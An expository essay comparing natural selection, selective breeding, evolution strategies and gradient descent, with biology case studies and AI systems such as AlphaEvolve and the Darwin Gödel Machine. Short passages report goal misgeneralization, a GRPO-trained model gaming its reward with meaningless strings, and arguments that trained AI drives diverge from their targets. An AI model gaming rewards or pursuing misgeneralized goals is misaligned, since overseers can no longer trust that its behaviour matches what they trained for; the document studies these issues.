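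Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found out why evolution strategies did so well. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, they soon reached a point where all 30 perturbed copies were worse than the original in nearly every round, yet the original kept improving. Replacing the original only when a copy beat it would have led to almost no progress. The scores were still useful because they showed which directions of change did the least harm, and directions that scored relatively well with large perturbations also tended to do so with small ones. Smaller perturbations produced some copies that beat the original, but training was slower because random jumps in the scores hid the real differences.

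In their mathematical model, each update moves the parameters a distance α along the gradient and about α × √(d/N) sideways, where N is the population size. For seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the sideways distance is 15,000 times the useful one. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the total drift of such models matches a random walk to within a few per cent, Dailey and colleagues report. The cost argument was therefore right about the geometry. Its mistake was to assume that sideways movement always does harm. With small perturbations and no accidental jumps in the scores, the expected gain from an update is about

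gain = α × |g| − (α²/2N) × tr(Q)

Here |g| is the steepness of the gradient and tr(Q) is the downward curvature of the score, summed over all directions. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. Directions in which the score is flat add nothing to tr(Q), and moving along them does not lower the score.

One update with the best α therefore achieves about N × λ/tr(Q) of the gain from the best exact gradient step, where λ is the curvature along the gradient. This holds when N is small compared with tr(Q)/λ. If a million directions are equally curved, a population of 30 gets 0.003 per cent of that gain. If only 1,000 are equally curved and the rest are flat, it gets 3 per cent. Language models already trained on text seem closer to the second case, at least for tasks like these. Qiu and colleagues suggested that the small populations might work because fine-tuning depends on relatively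 few dimensions.

Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, improved capable models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with even smaller populations of two, though they do not claim that two is always enough. They attribute some earlier failures to how researchers rescaled the scores. With only two copies, the usual rescaling turns their scores into +1 and −1, however small the difference between them.

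For training a model from scratch, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that makes very large populations practical. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, ordinary evolution strategies need nearly 17 million random numbers for each copy of the model. In its simplest form, EGGROLL needs only two random lists of 4,096 numbers, which it multiplies together. In a simplified model from *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026), this shortcut adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling variance at that width. Sarkar and colleagues proved that with small enough perturbations, the average update approaches the gradient as the number of parameters grows.

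EGGROLL was used to train a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a model of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation, but training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two models also had different architectures, and the one trained with EGGROLL used only whole numbers, so the comparison does not isolate the training method. A population of two did far worse than the larger ones. In fine-tuning, where much smaller populations suffice, a model trained with EGGROLL solved 35 per cent of Countdown problems, against 23 per cent for one trained with GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. On models from the Qwen family, the two methods did about equally well.

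Parameter changes that don't lower a model's performance on one task may still damage its other abilities. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that evolution strategies moved a model's parameters orders of magnitude further than GRPO, which left about 95 per cent of them unchanged. They link the larger changes to the loss of earlier abilities. But Qiu and colleagues had earlier found that when they rewarded a model for short answers, evolution strategies changed its outputs less than GRPO did. How much these models forget probably depends on the task and the settings.

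### Selective breeding as a rival comparison

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because breeders, like AI developers, have an aim. A dairy farmer, for example, measures progress towards that aim and decides which bulls will sire the next generation. Christiano expected that if people carefully bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, they would plausibly succeed, at least within the present range of human behaviour.

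Decades of selection for milk made American Holstein cows less fertile, because some of the genes that increase yield also reduce fertility. Lande's equation predicts such side effects, as with the finches' deeper bills. In 2003, breeders added fertility to the index they use to rank bulls, and the decline levelled off. They could correct this because failed pregnancies are easy to count. Breeders cannot select against a tendency that never appears in the animals they observe, and AI developers have the same problem with a model that behaves badly only in situations unlike its training.

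Breeding still works differently from gradient descent. A breeder has to wait for useful variants to appear, can choose only among whole animals, and can change the animals' minds only through their genomes. The comparison is strongest on control and is little help in judging how fast a process can search or how precisely it can change behaviour.

### What evolution implies about trained goals

Much of the dispute over these comparisons concerns which drives training would give an AI system. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that natural selection favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. People also use contraception, although selection favoured reproduction above everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that training an AI system towards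 a target will likewise produce drives that match the target during training but depart from it once the system has new options.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied to earlier versions of this argument in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment* (2022). He argued that evolution never trained human values directly, but produced a learning system with certain rewards, and that people acquired their values from experience within their lifetimes. He therefore compared AI training to learning within a lifetime, not to evolution. Developers can also examine a model during training and change the data or the rewards, whereas nothing corrected early humans for a tendency to like sucralose, an artificial sweetener that did not yet exist.

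Pope's reply weakens the inference but does not remove the problem. Gradient descent changes a model's parameters directly, but the loss still depends on the model's behaviour in training, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This experiment is more direct evidence about AI training than human history is, although it does not show how often large models acquire the wrong goals or how serious the consequences would be.

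Theorems about average steps cannot settle this question either, because methods whose average steps follow the same gradient can produce models that behave differently. In the experiment with short answers, GRPO sometimes learned to produce strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers penalised it enough for departing from the original model. Evolution strategies did not do this, even without such a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trick for gaining reward is less likely to succeed under evolution strategies, because the trick has to keep working when noise changes all the parameters.

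### Differences of degree and of kind

The comparison between evolution and AI training mixes two separate questions, namely how a process finds an improvement and what it then changes. Breeding and evolution strategies help to separate them:

| Process | Who sets the aim | How it finds an improvement | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Nobody | Some variants leave more descendants | Genomes |
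| Selective breeding | A breeder | The breeder compares animals and chooses parents | Genomes |
| Evolution strategies | An engineer | The program compares randomly altered copies | A model's parameters |
| Gradient descent | An engineer | The program calculates a slope for every parameter | A model's parameters |

Selection takes more work than gradient descent, but this is a difference of degree. The gap depends on how many directions affect the score, and it ranges from almost nothing in some fine-tuning to a factor of 180 or more in training from scratch. Noise is also a matter of degree, since larger populations reduce it and ordinary gradient descent has some too, because it samples its training examples. A stated aim separates natural selection from every deliberate method, including deliberate selection, so it doesn't show that selection itself is a different kind of search from gradient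 descent.

Gradient descent differs in kind from natural selection because it doesn't need variants. Selection has no effect on a population of identical members, but gradient descent can improve even a single model. Evolution strategies fall in between. They need variants, but they delete every variant after scoring it and build the next model from a weighted average in which poor variants count negatively. Natural selection has no equivalent, because no organism can leave a negative number of offspring. Dailey and colleagues recount that the original evolution strategies of the 1960s compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one, but current versions work more like gradient estimation.

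AI training changes a mind directly, while biological evolution changes the genome that helps build one. This is also a difference in kind, but it doesn't distinguish gradient descent from selection. Evolution strategies use selection to alter the same parameters as backpropagation. Any future process that copied some trained models more than others would also be selection, and it would pass on everything those models had learned, with no genomic bottleneck.

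Gradient descent belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, as an automated form of guided variation. Like selection, it proceeds by small local improvements, but its intermediate models do not have to survive and reproduce, which affects what it can build. Developers still train several versions of a model and release the ones that test best, and customers choose among the products of different companies. Selection can act at both stages, on variants that gradient descent has already improved.

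## How the need to survive at every step limits what selection can build

Every ancestor of a living animal had to survive and reproduce, whereas a language model can be useless halfway through training without any harm to the finished model. Selection favours variants that leave more descendants now, so a mutation that lowers fitness today tends to disappear even if it is the first step towards something much better. If every route to a design passes through worse designs, selection will usually fail to build it.

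The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured this in 1932 as a landscape in which each point is a combination of genes and its height is that combination's fitness. Selection moves a population uphill until it reaches a peak, where every small change leads down. A higher peak may be nearby, across a valley of lower fitness. Real life is more complicated, because genomes can change in millions of directions and the landscape shifts with the environment.

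### A nerve that takes the long way round

The left recurrent laryngeal nerve connects the brain to the larynx, but it first runs down into the chest, loops under the aorta and climbs back up the neck. The detour is about 10 centimetres in humans, and in large giraffes the nerve approaches five metres, according to McGill University.

In fish, the equivalent nerve takes a fairly direct route past the arteries of the gills. In the embryos of land vertebrates, it forms before the neck lengthens and passes behind an artery that later sits in the chest. As longer necks evolved, a slightly longer nerve worked well enough in each generation. To take the short route, the nerve would have to form on the other side of the artery, and no series of small changes in length could move it there.

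The detour is less wasteful than it looks because, as the palaeontologist Matt Wedel points out, the nerve also supplies parts of the oesophagus and trachea. In fewer than 1 per cent of people, an artery on the right side develops unusually and the right-hand nerve runs almost directly to the larynx, usually without causing trouble. The nerve is good evidence that selection can leave an awkward layout in place for hundreds of millions of years. It's weaker evidence that a fitness valley is the reason, because the right mutation may simply be rare or the benefit too small to matter.

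### Five mutations in every order

To find out which intermediate forms selection would favour, researchers have to build and test them all. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) did this in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* for a bacterial gene whose enzyme destroys antibiotics related to penicillin. Five mutations together make bacteria more resistant to one such drug, cefotaxime. The team made all 32 combinations, put each into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and measured the lowest concentration of the drug that stopped growth. This was 0.088 micrograms per millilitre for the original gene and 4,100 for the gene with all five mutations, about 47,000 times as high.

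Five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. The team counted an order as open to selection only if every mutation raised resistance when it occurred, and only 18 qualified. Just two of the five mutations raise resistance on their own, which rules out 72 orders at the first step. Another 30 fail at a later step.

The failures come from how the mutations interact. The mutation G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable. M182T makes the enzyme more stable but slightly less active. M182T doesn't benefit the original gene, but after G238S it raises the cefotaxime concentration needed to stop growth from 1.4 to 32 micrograms, because the enzyme now needs the extra stability. Geneticists call it sign epistasis when a mutation can help or harm depending on which others are already present.

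Some of the open orders are much more likely than others. Half of all populations would follow just four of them if every beneficial mutation had the same chance of spreading, and just two if mutations with larger benefits were more likely to spread, which seems realistic.

This result limits the routes that selection can take to the resistant gene, but a population could not get stuck on a lower peak, because from each of the other 31 combinations at least one of the missing mutations raises resistance. Weinreich and colleagues had chosen the five mutations because they were known to work well together, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a design that selection cannot reach. They concluded that the evolution of proteins may be surprisingly repeatable.

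### Citrate in one population of twelve

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor. Every day, his laboratory transfers 1 per cent of each population to fresh broth, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes samples that researchers can later revive. The broth contains a little glucose and about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take in when oxygen is present. Any cell that could take it in would have a large food supply to itself.

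The *E. coli* populations mostly improved in similar ways. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population became about 70 per cent fitter than the ancestor over 50,000 generations, and pairs of populations usually differed in fitness by only a few per cent. But only one population evolved the ability to use citrate, after about 31,000 generations. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) observed in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that it was still the only one after 30 years.

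Either the ability to use citrate needed an extremely rare mutation, or it needed earlier mutations that the other populations lacked. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by reviving frozen bacteria from different times and letting them evolve again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. The replays produced 17 citrate-using mutants from 13 of the 270 evolved strains tested, and all 13 strains came from generation 20,000 or later. If a single rare mutation had been enough, the early strains should have produced these mutants as often as the late ones.

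Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, then worked out what had changed. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed one copy of the gene beside a genetic switch that works in oxygen. At first this helped very little. When the team engineered the same arrangement into a strain from just before the trait took hold, the cells took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate after the glucose ran out, far longer than the 24 hours between transfers to fresh broth in the main experiment. The engineered cells still had a 1 per cent advantage over otherwise identical cells. Extra copies of the arrangement later made the trait effective, and the population grew several-fold.

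To test whether the rest of the genome mattered, the team inserted many copies of the new arrangement into several strains. The ancestor and strains from two other lineages grew slowly and erratically on citrate, while a strain from the lineage that produced the citrate users grew well. In the earlier replays, 8 of 37 strains assigned to that lineage had produced citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two.

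The steps toward citrate use that researchers have tested seem to have been useful when they occurred, so the bacteria may not have had to cross a valley. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identified an earlier mutation that helped cells grow on acetate, a bacterial waste product. The same mutation later helped the first, weak citrate users avoid extinction. Leon and colleagues concluded that the population had to retain its potential to evolve the trait until competition from other improvements subsided. The experiment is therefore better evidence that results depend on history than that valleys block progress. All twelve populations could have benefited greatly from using citrate, but eleven did not evolve the ability in tens of thousands of generations.

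### Ways round a valley and across it

An intermediate form has to work, but its function can differ from that of the final form. The citrate transporter helped *E. coli* live without oxygen before it became useful when oxygen was present. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm, or attracted mates, before any dinosaurs flew. People who make the old objection that half a wing is useless assume that wings are useful only for flight.

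The strict rule that leaves 18 orders open excludes neutral mutations, which don't change resistance but sometimes spread by chance. By the measurements of Weinreich and colleagues, allowing these mutations raises the number of open orders to 76. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* (Roy, 2009) likewise found that neutral mutations open more routes to cefotaxime resistance. Neutral mutations spread much less often than beneficial ones, so many of these extra routes are unlikely.

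*Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* examined variants at four positions in a protein and found that a population can also get around some dead ends by a detour, in which it gains a mutation and later loses it. A study limited to two versions of each position, like that of Weinreich and colleagues, misses many such detours.

Adding a second drug can remove a fitness valley. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Beta-Lactamase CTX-M-1 Cluster Enzymes* traced the possible routes between two forms of a related enzyme. With the antibiotic ceftazidime alone, every route included at least one step that could only have happened by chance. With both ceftazidime and cefotaxime present, selection favoured every step after the first on six of the routes.

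Populations can still cross a valley that has no way round, because chance can spread a harmful mutation to every member of a small population. A standard formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives a new mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent about a 0.3 per cent chance of taking over a population of 100 single-celled organisms, roughly a third of the chance for a neutral mutation. In a population of 1,000, the harmful mutation's chance falls to about one in 24 billion.

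In a large population, the harmful mutation doesn't need to take over. A few cells always carry it, and one of them may acquire a second mutation that makes the pair beneficial. If there are N cells, each mutation occurs at rate u, and the first mutation lowers fitness by a fraction s, then about N × u/s cells carry the first mutation at any time. The pair appears at a rate of about

N × u²/s

per generation. Suppose u is one in a billion and s is 1 per cent. A trillion cells then produce the pair about once in 10,000 generations, and a billion cells about once in 10 million. Most new pairs also die out by chance unless their advantage is large, which lengthens the wait. If the population has to pass through two harmful forms instead of one, each 1 per cent less fit than the original, the wait becomes 10 million times longer. Large populations can therefore cross narrow valleys fairly easily,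 but a wide valley can stop almost any population.

### Can past selection prepare for the future?

Past selection influences which variants arise. Mutations are undirected, but they produce some changes to the body more often than others. For example, the same genes guide the growth of the left and right legs, so one mutation can lengthen both. If each leg needed its own mutation, the first would produce a lopsided, less fit animal, and the population would have to cross this fitness valley to evolve longer legs.

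Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful variation its evolvability. Selection can clearly change evolvability, but it is harder to see how selection could improve it for future conditions. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes the conventional view that evolution cannot produce adaptations for an environment the lineage has not yet encountered. A way of growing a body that succeeds now may also obstruct later adaptations.

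Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, reply that learning faces the same difficulty and often overcomes it. A student who has practised on old problems can solve new ones of the same type. Repeated selection is evolution's equivalent of practice. When selection repeatedly favours certain traits together, it can also favour interactions between genes that produce those traits together, much as a neural network strengthens connections between units that are often active at the same time. Later mutations then tend to produce new versions of combinations that worked before.

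This works only if selection picks up a general pattern. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, contrast such patterns with "quick fixes" that suit only past environments. Quick fixes are like overfitting in machine learning, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. In their simulations, randomly varying the environment and penalising interactions between genes both helped to prevent overfitting.

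Evolution can therefore learn in the limited sense of carrying information about past successes into new situations. It doesn't predict the future, and what it has learned can hinder adaptation when conditions change in a new way. For example, genes that keep the two sides of the body alike help a running animal, but they make it harder for a crab to evolve one oversized claw, even when that claw would be useful. Fiddler crabs evolved such a claw anyway, so these obstacles are not always permanent.

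### Do gradient descent and design escape the limit?

Gradient descent is also short-sighted, because each update ignores where later updates will lead. Suppose a network has to learn to tell whether a random string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s in 30 secret positions. A network that tracks 29 of these positions does no better than guessing, because the thirtieth digit reverses the answer half the time. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) showed that for such problems the gradient contains almost no information about which positions matter. Selection among random mutants would have the same problem.

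However, a model in training doesn't have to be good at anything, as long as small changes to its parameters can reduce the loss. A language model might raise the probability it gives the correct next word from one in 50,000 to one in 10,000. It would still nearly always be wrong, but the loss would fall and training would continue. Engineers can also change the loss, start with easier examples or restart from different parameters. The intermediates in gradient descent therefore don't have to be viable, but they still have to score progressively better on some measure.

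Human designers can deliberately go through a stage that is worse than both the original design and the finished one. In 1886, most railways in the American South had rails about three inches further apart than those in the North. A half-converted railway would have been worse than either system. After months of preparation, the companies stopped the trains, and workers moved one rail inward along more than 11,000 miles of track in two days. Selection could not produce a similar change in the route of a giraffe's nerve, because giraffes must be able to breathe and swallow at every stage.

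A design project doesn't have to work at every stage, but someone has to keep paying for it, just as the workers needed wages while the trains stood still. For example, a project might cost $10 million a year for eight years and then earn $30 million a year for ten, returning $300 million on $80 million. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, it is worth about $92 million today. Investors in risky ventures may demand 20 per cent, and at that rate it is worth about minus $9 million, so they would reject it. A firm could also run out of money in the sixth year, before the project starts to earn.

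Firms get through such valleys with reserves, patient investors or other income. ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing computer chips, worked for about two decades on a method that uses extreme ultraviolet light before chipmakers adopted it for mass production. Sales of older machines supported the company, and in 2012 three of its largest customers agreed to help pay for the research. Governments and universities can wait longer than most firms, though they also cancel projects. Competition reduces how long a firm can wait, so a designer under strong competition may behave more like natural selection than one with a secure budget does.

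### Possible forms and reachable forms

The forms that selection can build in a given time depend on the starting point, the size of the population and the environments it passes through. They are almost certainly fewer than the forms that would work. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, and life can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. Nobody knows how many of the rest would be useful, or how many of the useful ones selection can't reach because too many of the intermediate sequences would be less fit.

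A form's absence from nature doesn't prove that a fitness valley blocked it. No animal has wheels on axles, perhaps because a half-formed wheel would be useless and blood vessels cannot cross a freely turning joint. But wheels also work poorly on rough ground, so an animal might have gained little from them even if they had been easy to evolve. To show that a valley was responsible, biologists would have to show that the form would have been fitter and that every plausible route to it was closed. Weinreich and colleagues could test every combination of five mutations, but nobody can test every combination for a whole animal.

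The argument also does not prove that designers can build everything selection can. They can cross some valleys that selection cannot, but they start from what they already know, and engineers still cannot build a living cell from simple chemicals. The argument does give good reason to expect that design will produce forms selection would not have reached, which supports the claim that selection could lose its place as the source of new adaptations. It gives little evidence about whether selection will stop determining what persists.

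## Search directed by learning and foresight

Engineers can rebuild a whole railway in two days, but only after someone has thought of a better one. The main candidate to replace selection is a system that designs its own improvements, such as an AI agent that writes new versions of its own program, tests them and keeps the best. These improvements would enter the Price equation through the transmission term, which would then be large and consistent in direction. Writers have expected something like this for more than thirty years, but they disagree about how much selection would still matter.

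### From artificial life to an age of design

Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted a new class of organisms that would evolve extremely fast because their reproduction would be at least partly under conscious control. They adapted an idea from the French naturalist Lamarck, who thought that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. In their version, the giraffe realises that its young would do better with longer necks and edits their genes. They expected people to edit the machines' designs at first, for commercial reasons, much as car makers revise their blueprints. The machines could take over as they became more intelligent.

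Farmer and Belin expected this speed because organisms would pass on what they had learned and new features would come from design instead of random guessing. Design matters a great deal for software, because a random change to a program usually breaks it. They observed that the computer viruses of their day evolved mainly because programmers rewrote them.

In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) imagined a later stage in which machine minds in space mostly rebuild themselves instead of having offspring. Such a mind could keep a good design while changing its materials, as radio makers did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors in the same type of circuit. No animal species could suddenly switch to iron bones. Yet Moravec thought that Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter", because forethought works worst on things more complex than the thinker and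 prototypes reveal only short-term problems. Some minds would therefore make fatal mistakes, and others would take their place.

He also expected each mind to have a constitution, a set of general principles that it would rarely change even as it redesigned everything else. Selection would slowly make minds with more effective constitutions more numerous, although design would produce nearly all the visible change.

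Eliezer Yudkowsky put more weight on feedback. In *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008), he pointed out that natural selection built ever more complex organisms while the selection process itself hardly changed. Humans later improved their tools and scientific methods, but they still think with evolved brains. An AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would improve its ability to make further improvements. Whether progress would then become very rapid depends on whether that ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Hanson, who debated him that year, expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across an economy, which would leave many competitors in place.

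Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, draws a sharper distinction between replication and design. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he divides the history of the universe into four stages, from dust through stars and life to designed entities. He uses "replication" to mean that people can make more people without understanding how a mind works. Designers who understood a mind could change it in new ways and at different speeds. AI systems might then design other AI systems, which "may not be replicated at all". Sutton had also used the idea in a lecture, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which the Canadian institute Amii published.

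Present AI systems fit this description poorly. Engineers understand how they train a model, but they can explain only a little of how the trained parameters produce its behaviour. Software is also easier to copy than any organism, and Sutton discusses an AI that sends out copies of itself to study distant subjects and report back. His argument that AI will succeed humans also relies on competition, because he thinks that no organisation can speak for humanity and that the most intelligent entities will gain resources and power over time. If the winners also leave more copies than the losers, they are under selection even if they were designed.

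### Three ways of adapting

Lo and Zhao put numbers on the claim that directed search is faster. Their model has an environment with two states, and a plant makes a convenient illustration. Each of its seeds suits either wet years or dry ones. In a wet year, every wet-type seed leaves m offspring and every dry-type seed leaves none, and a dry year does the reverse. The inherited behaviour, f, is the share of wet-type seeds. If wet years come with probability p, the plant's lineage has an expected logarithmic growth of

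p × ln(m × f) + (1 − p) × ln(m × (1 − f))

per generation. This is highest when f equals p. A lineage with only wet-type seeds grows fastest in wet years, but the first dry year wipes it out.

Any other behaviour costs the lineage some growth. Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret and show that it equals

p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

which information theorists know as relative entropy, a measure of the cost of acting on the wrong probabilities.

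Suppose that half of all years used to be wet and that four-fifths now are. The best behaviour has moved from 0.5 to 0.8, and a lineage that keeps the old behaviour has a regret of

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193

nats per generation (a nat is a unit based on natural logarithms). Since e^(−0.193) is about 0.825, the old lineage typically falls 17.5 per cent further behind each generation.

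Under Darwinian evolution, each lineage's behaviour stays fixed and only its share of the population changes. Suppose one plant in a million already has the new behaviour. A wet year multiplies the ratio of plants with the behaviour to plants without it by 1.6, a dry year multiplies it by 0.4, and on average the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.193 a generation. For the lineage to reach half the population, the logarithm must rise by ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, which takes about 72 generations. If no plant had the new behaviour, selection would never produce it, since the model leaves out mutation.

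Under Lamarckian evolution, members of the unfit lineage also learn and pass on what they have learned. In each generation, they close a fraction λ of the gap between their behaviour and the best behaviour. Under agent-directed evolution, the unfit lineage first generates n variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to ρ. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the best behaviour, and that variant then learns as before. Selection between the two lineages continues under all three mechanisms.

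The table applies these rules to the example. Learning closes a fifth of the gap in each generation, and the agent makes one variant, which can close up to half of the gap. Δ is the starting regret, 0.193, and G is the average gain from search, 0.307. At a rate of κ, regret eventually shrinks by a factor of e^κ per generation.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Generations until regret falls to 1 per cent |
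|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.385 | about 85 |
| Lamarckian | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.446 | 12 |
| Agent-directed | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 1.060 | about 5 |

The first two rates are close, but the times differ greatly because selection requires a rare lineage to become common and learning doesn't. In the first generation, learning moves the population's average behaviour by 0.06 and selection by about one ten-millionth, so the transmission term is about half a million times as large as the selection term. In Lo and Zhao's own simulations, the best behaviour moves from 0.4 to 0.6, and one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. The simulations took 145 generations under Darwinian evolution, 22 under Lamarckian evolution and 6.2 with one variant per generation.

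This ranking holds only if learning closes a larger fraction of the gap in each generation than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is the 17.5 per cent by which the unfit lineage falls behind. In the simulations, when learning closed only 1 per cent of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution took 223 generations, longer than selection alone. Slow learning reduces the unfit lineage's disadvantage, which helps it survive before it has closed the gap.

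### How much search adds

Directed search still contains some selection. Suppose the agent in the example makes four variants of a source at 0.5. The variants average 0.575, and the best of the four averages 0.62. Of the total gain of 0.12, 0.075 comes from the variants being better on average than their source, and 0.045 comes from keeping the best one. The 0.045 is a selection term when comparing the four variants, but the entire 0.12 belongs to the transmission term when comparing whole lineages. Whether design has replaced selection therefore depends on whether one is comparing variants or lineages.

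Random variants would do almost as well in this model. If each were equally likely to move towards the best behaviour or away from it, by up to 0.15, the best of four would still gain 0.09 on average. But the model has only one trait, so half of all random changes help. In a real program nearly every random edit breaks something, so a good guess about what to change helps far more than it does in the model.

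Extra variants bring diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, where a single variant can close the whole gap, the gain from n variants is

G = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

and 10,000 variants give 9.8 times the gain of one. If a variant can close at most half the gap, even an unlimited number gives only about 2.3 times the gain of one. When variants cost money, Lo and Zhao find that an agent should make fewer of them on harder problems, since each attempt achieves less.

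They give a recent example of very large-scale search. By OpenAI's account, in September 2026 about 10,000 agents working in parallel produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. The agents took about 88 hours, plus 17 to put the proof into a form that a computer can check. They shared their intermediate findings, which the model doesn't allow for, so the formula may understate what the larger number of agents achieved.

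Much of Lo and Zhao's ranking follows from their assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator can always tell which one is closest to the best behaviour. The model shows how fast adaptation becomes if agents have good foresight and an accurate test, but not whether real agents have either.

### Language models as the source of variation

The best-known working systems combine design with selection. A user of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator that scores candidates. Language models read some of the better programs and write changes to them. The evaluator runs the changed programs, and only correct ones with top scores go back into the pool, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The system also maintains diversity, for example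 by keeping separate subpopulations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the loop to natural selection, with the language model as the source of mutations and the evaluator as the fitness function.

Alexander Novikov and colleagues reported the first results in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It also sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve relies on, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. *CodeEvolve* (2025) applies the method in an open-source system built outside Google, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

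*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, applies the same loop to the agent that writes the code. The system started from a simple coding agent and ran for 80 rounds. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent, and its score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the program around it, such as better tools for editing files.

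The Darwin Gödel Machine kept weaker agents as possible parents, and two of the changes in its best agent's lineage lowered the score. An archive like this can cross a fitness valley more easily than a natural population because stored agents remain available without having to compete.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined where such gains come from, using 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 problems from mathematics and programming contests. The most common edits adjusted numbers in the program, but edits that changed its structure, made it more efficient or brought in an outside library were more likely to raise the score. About 30 per cent of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines that had earlier disappeared from the program. The best program was typically six steps from the starting program in mathematics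 and four in the contests, so most of the 100 rounds in each run contributed nothing to it.

Such short lines of descent suggest that most of a program's structure comes from the language model. Choosing one program out of 100 supplies at most 6.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 100), and six successive choices would supply at most about 40, while a hundred-line program contains thousands of bits. Scores and error messages fed back to the model add some more, but the model must already contain a great deal of information about programming. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary methods.

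Selection still matters in systems where a language model writes programs, because many of the programs are bad and the model cannot reliably identify them in advance. These systems fit the milder claims about the end of evolution, since the model supplies most of the useful structure and selection mainly sorts the model's output.

### How much AI research AI does

AI companies have begun to publish figures, all self-reported, on how much of their own research AI does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.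 Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

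An outside test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that the share of code an AI writes is a poor guide to the share of research it could do alone.

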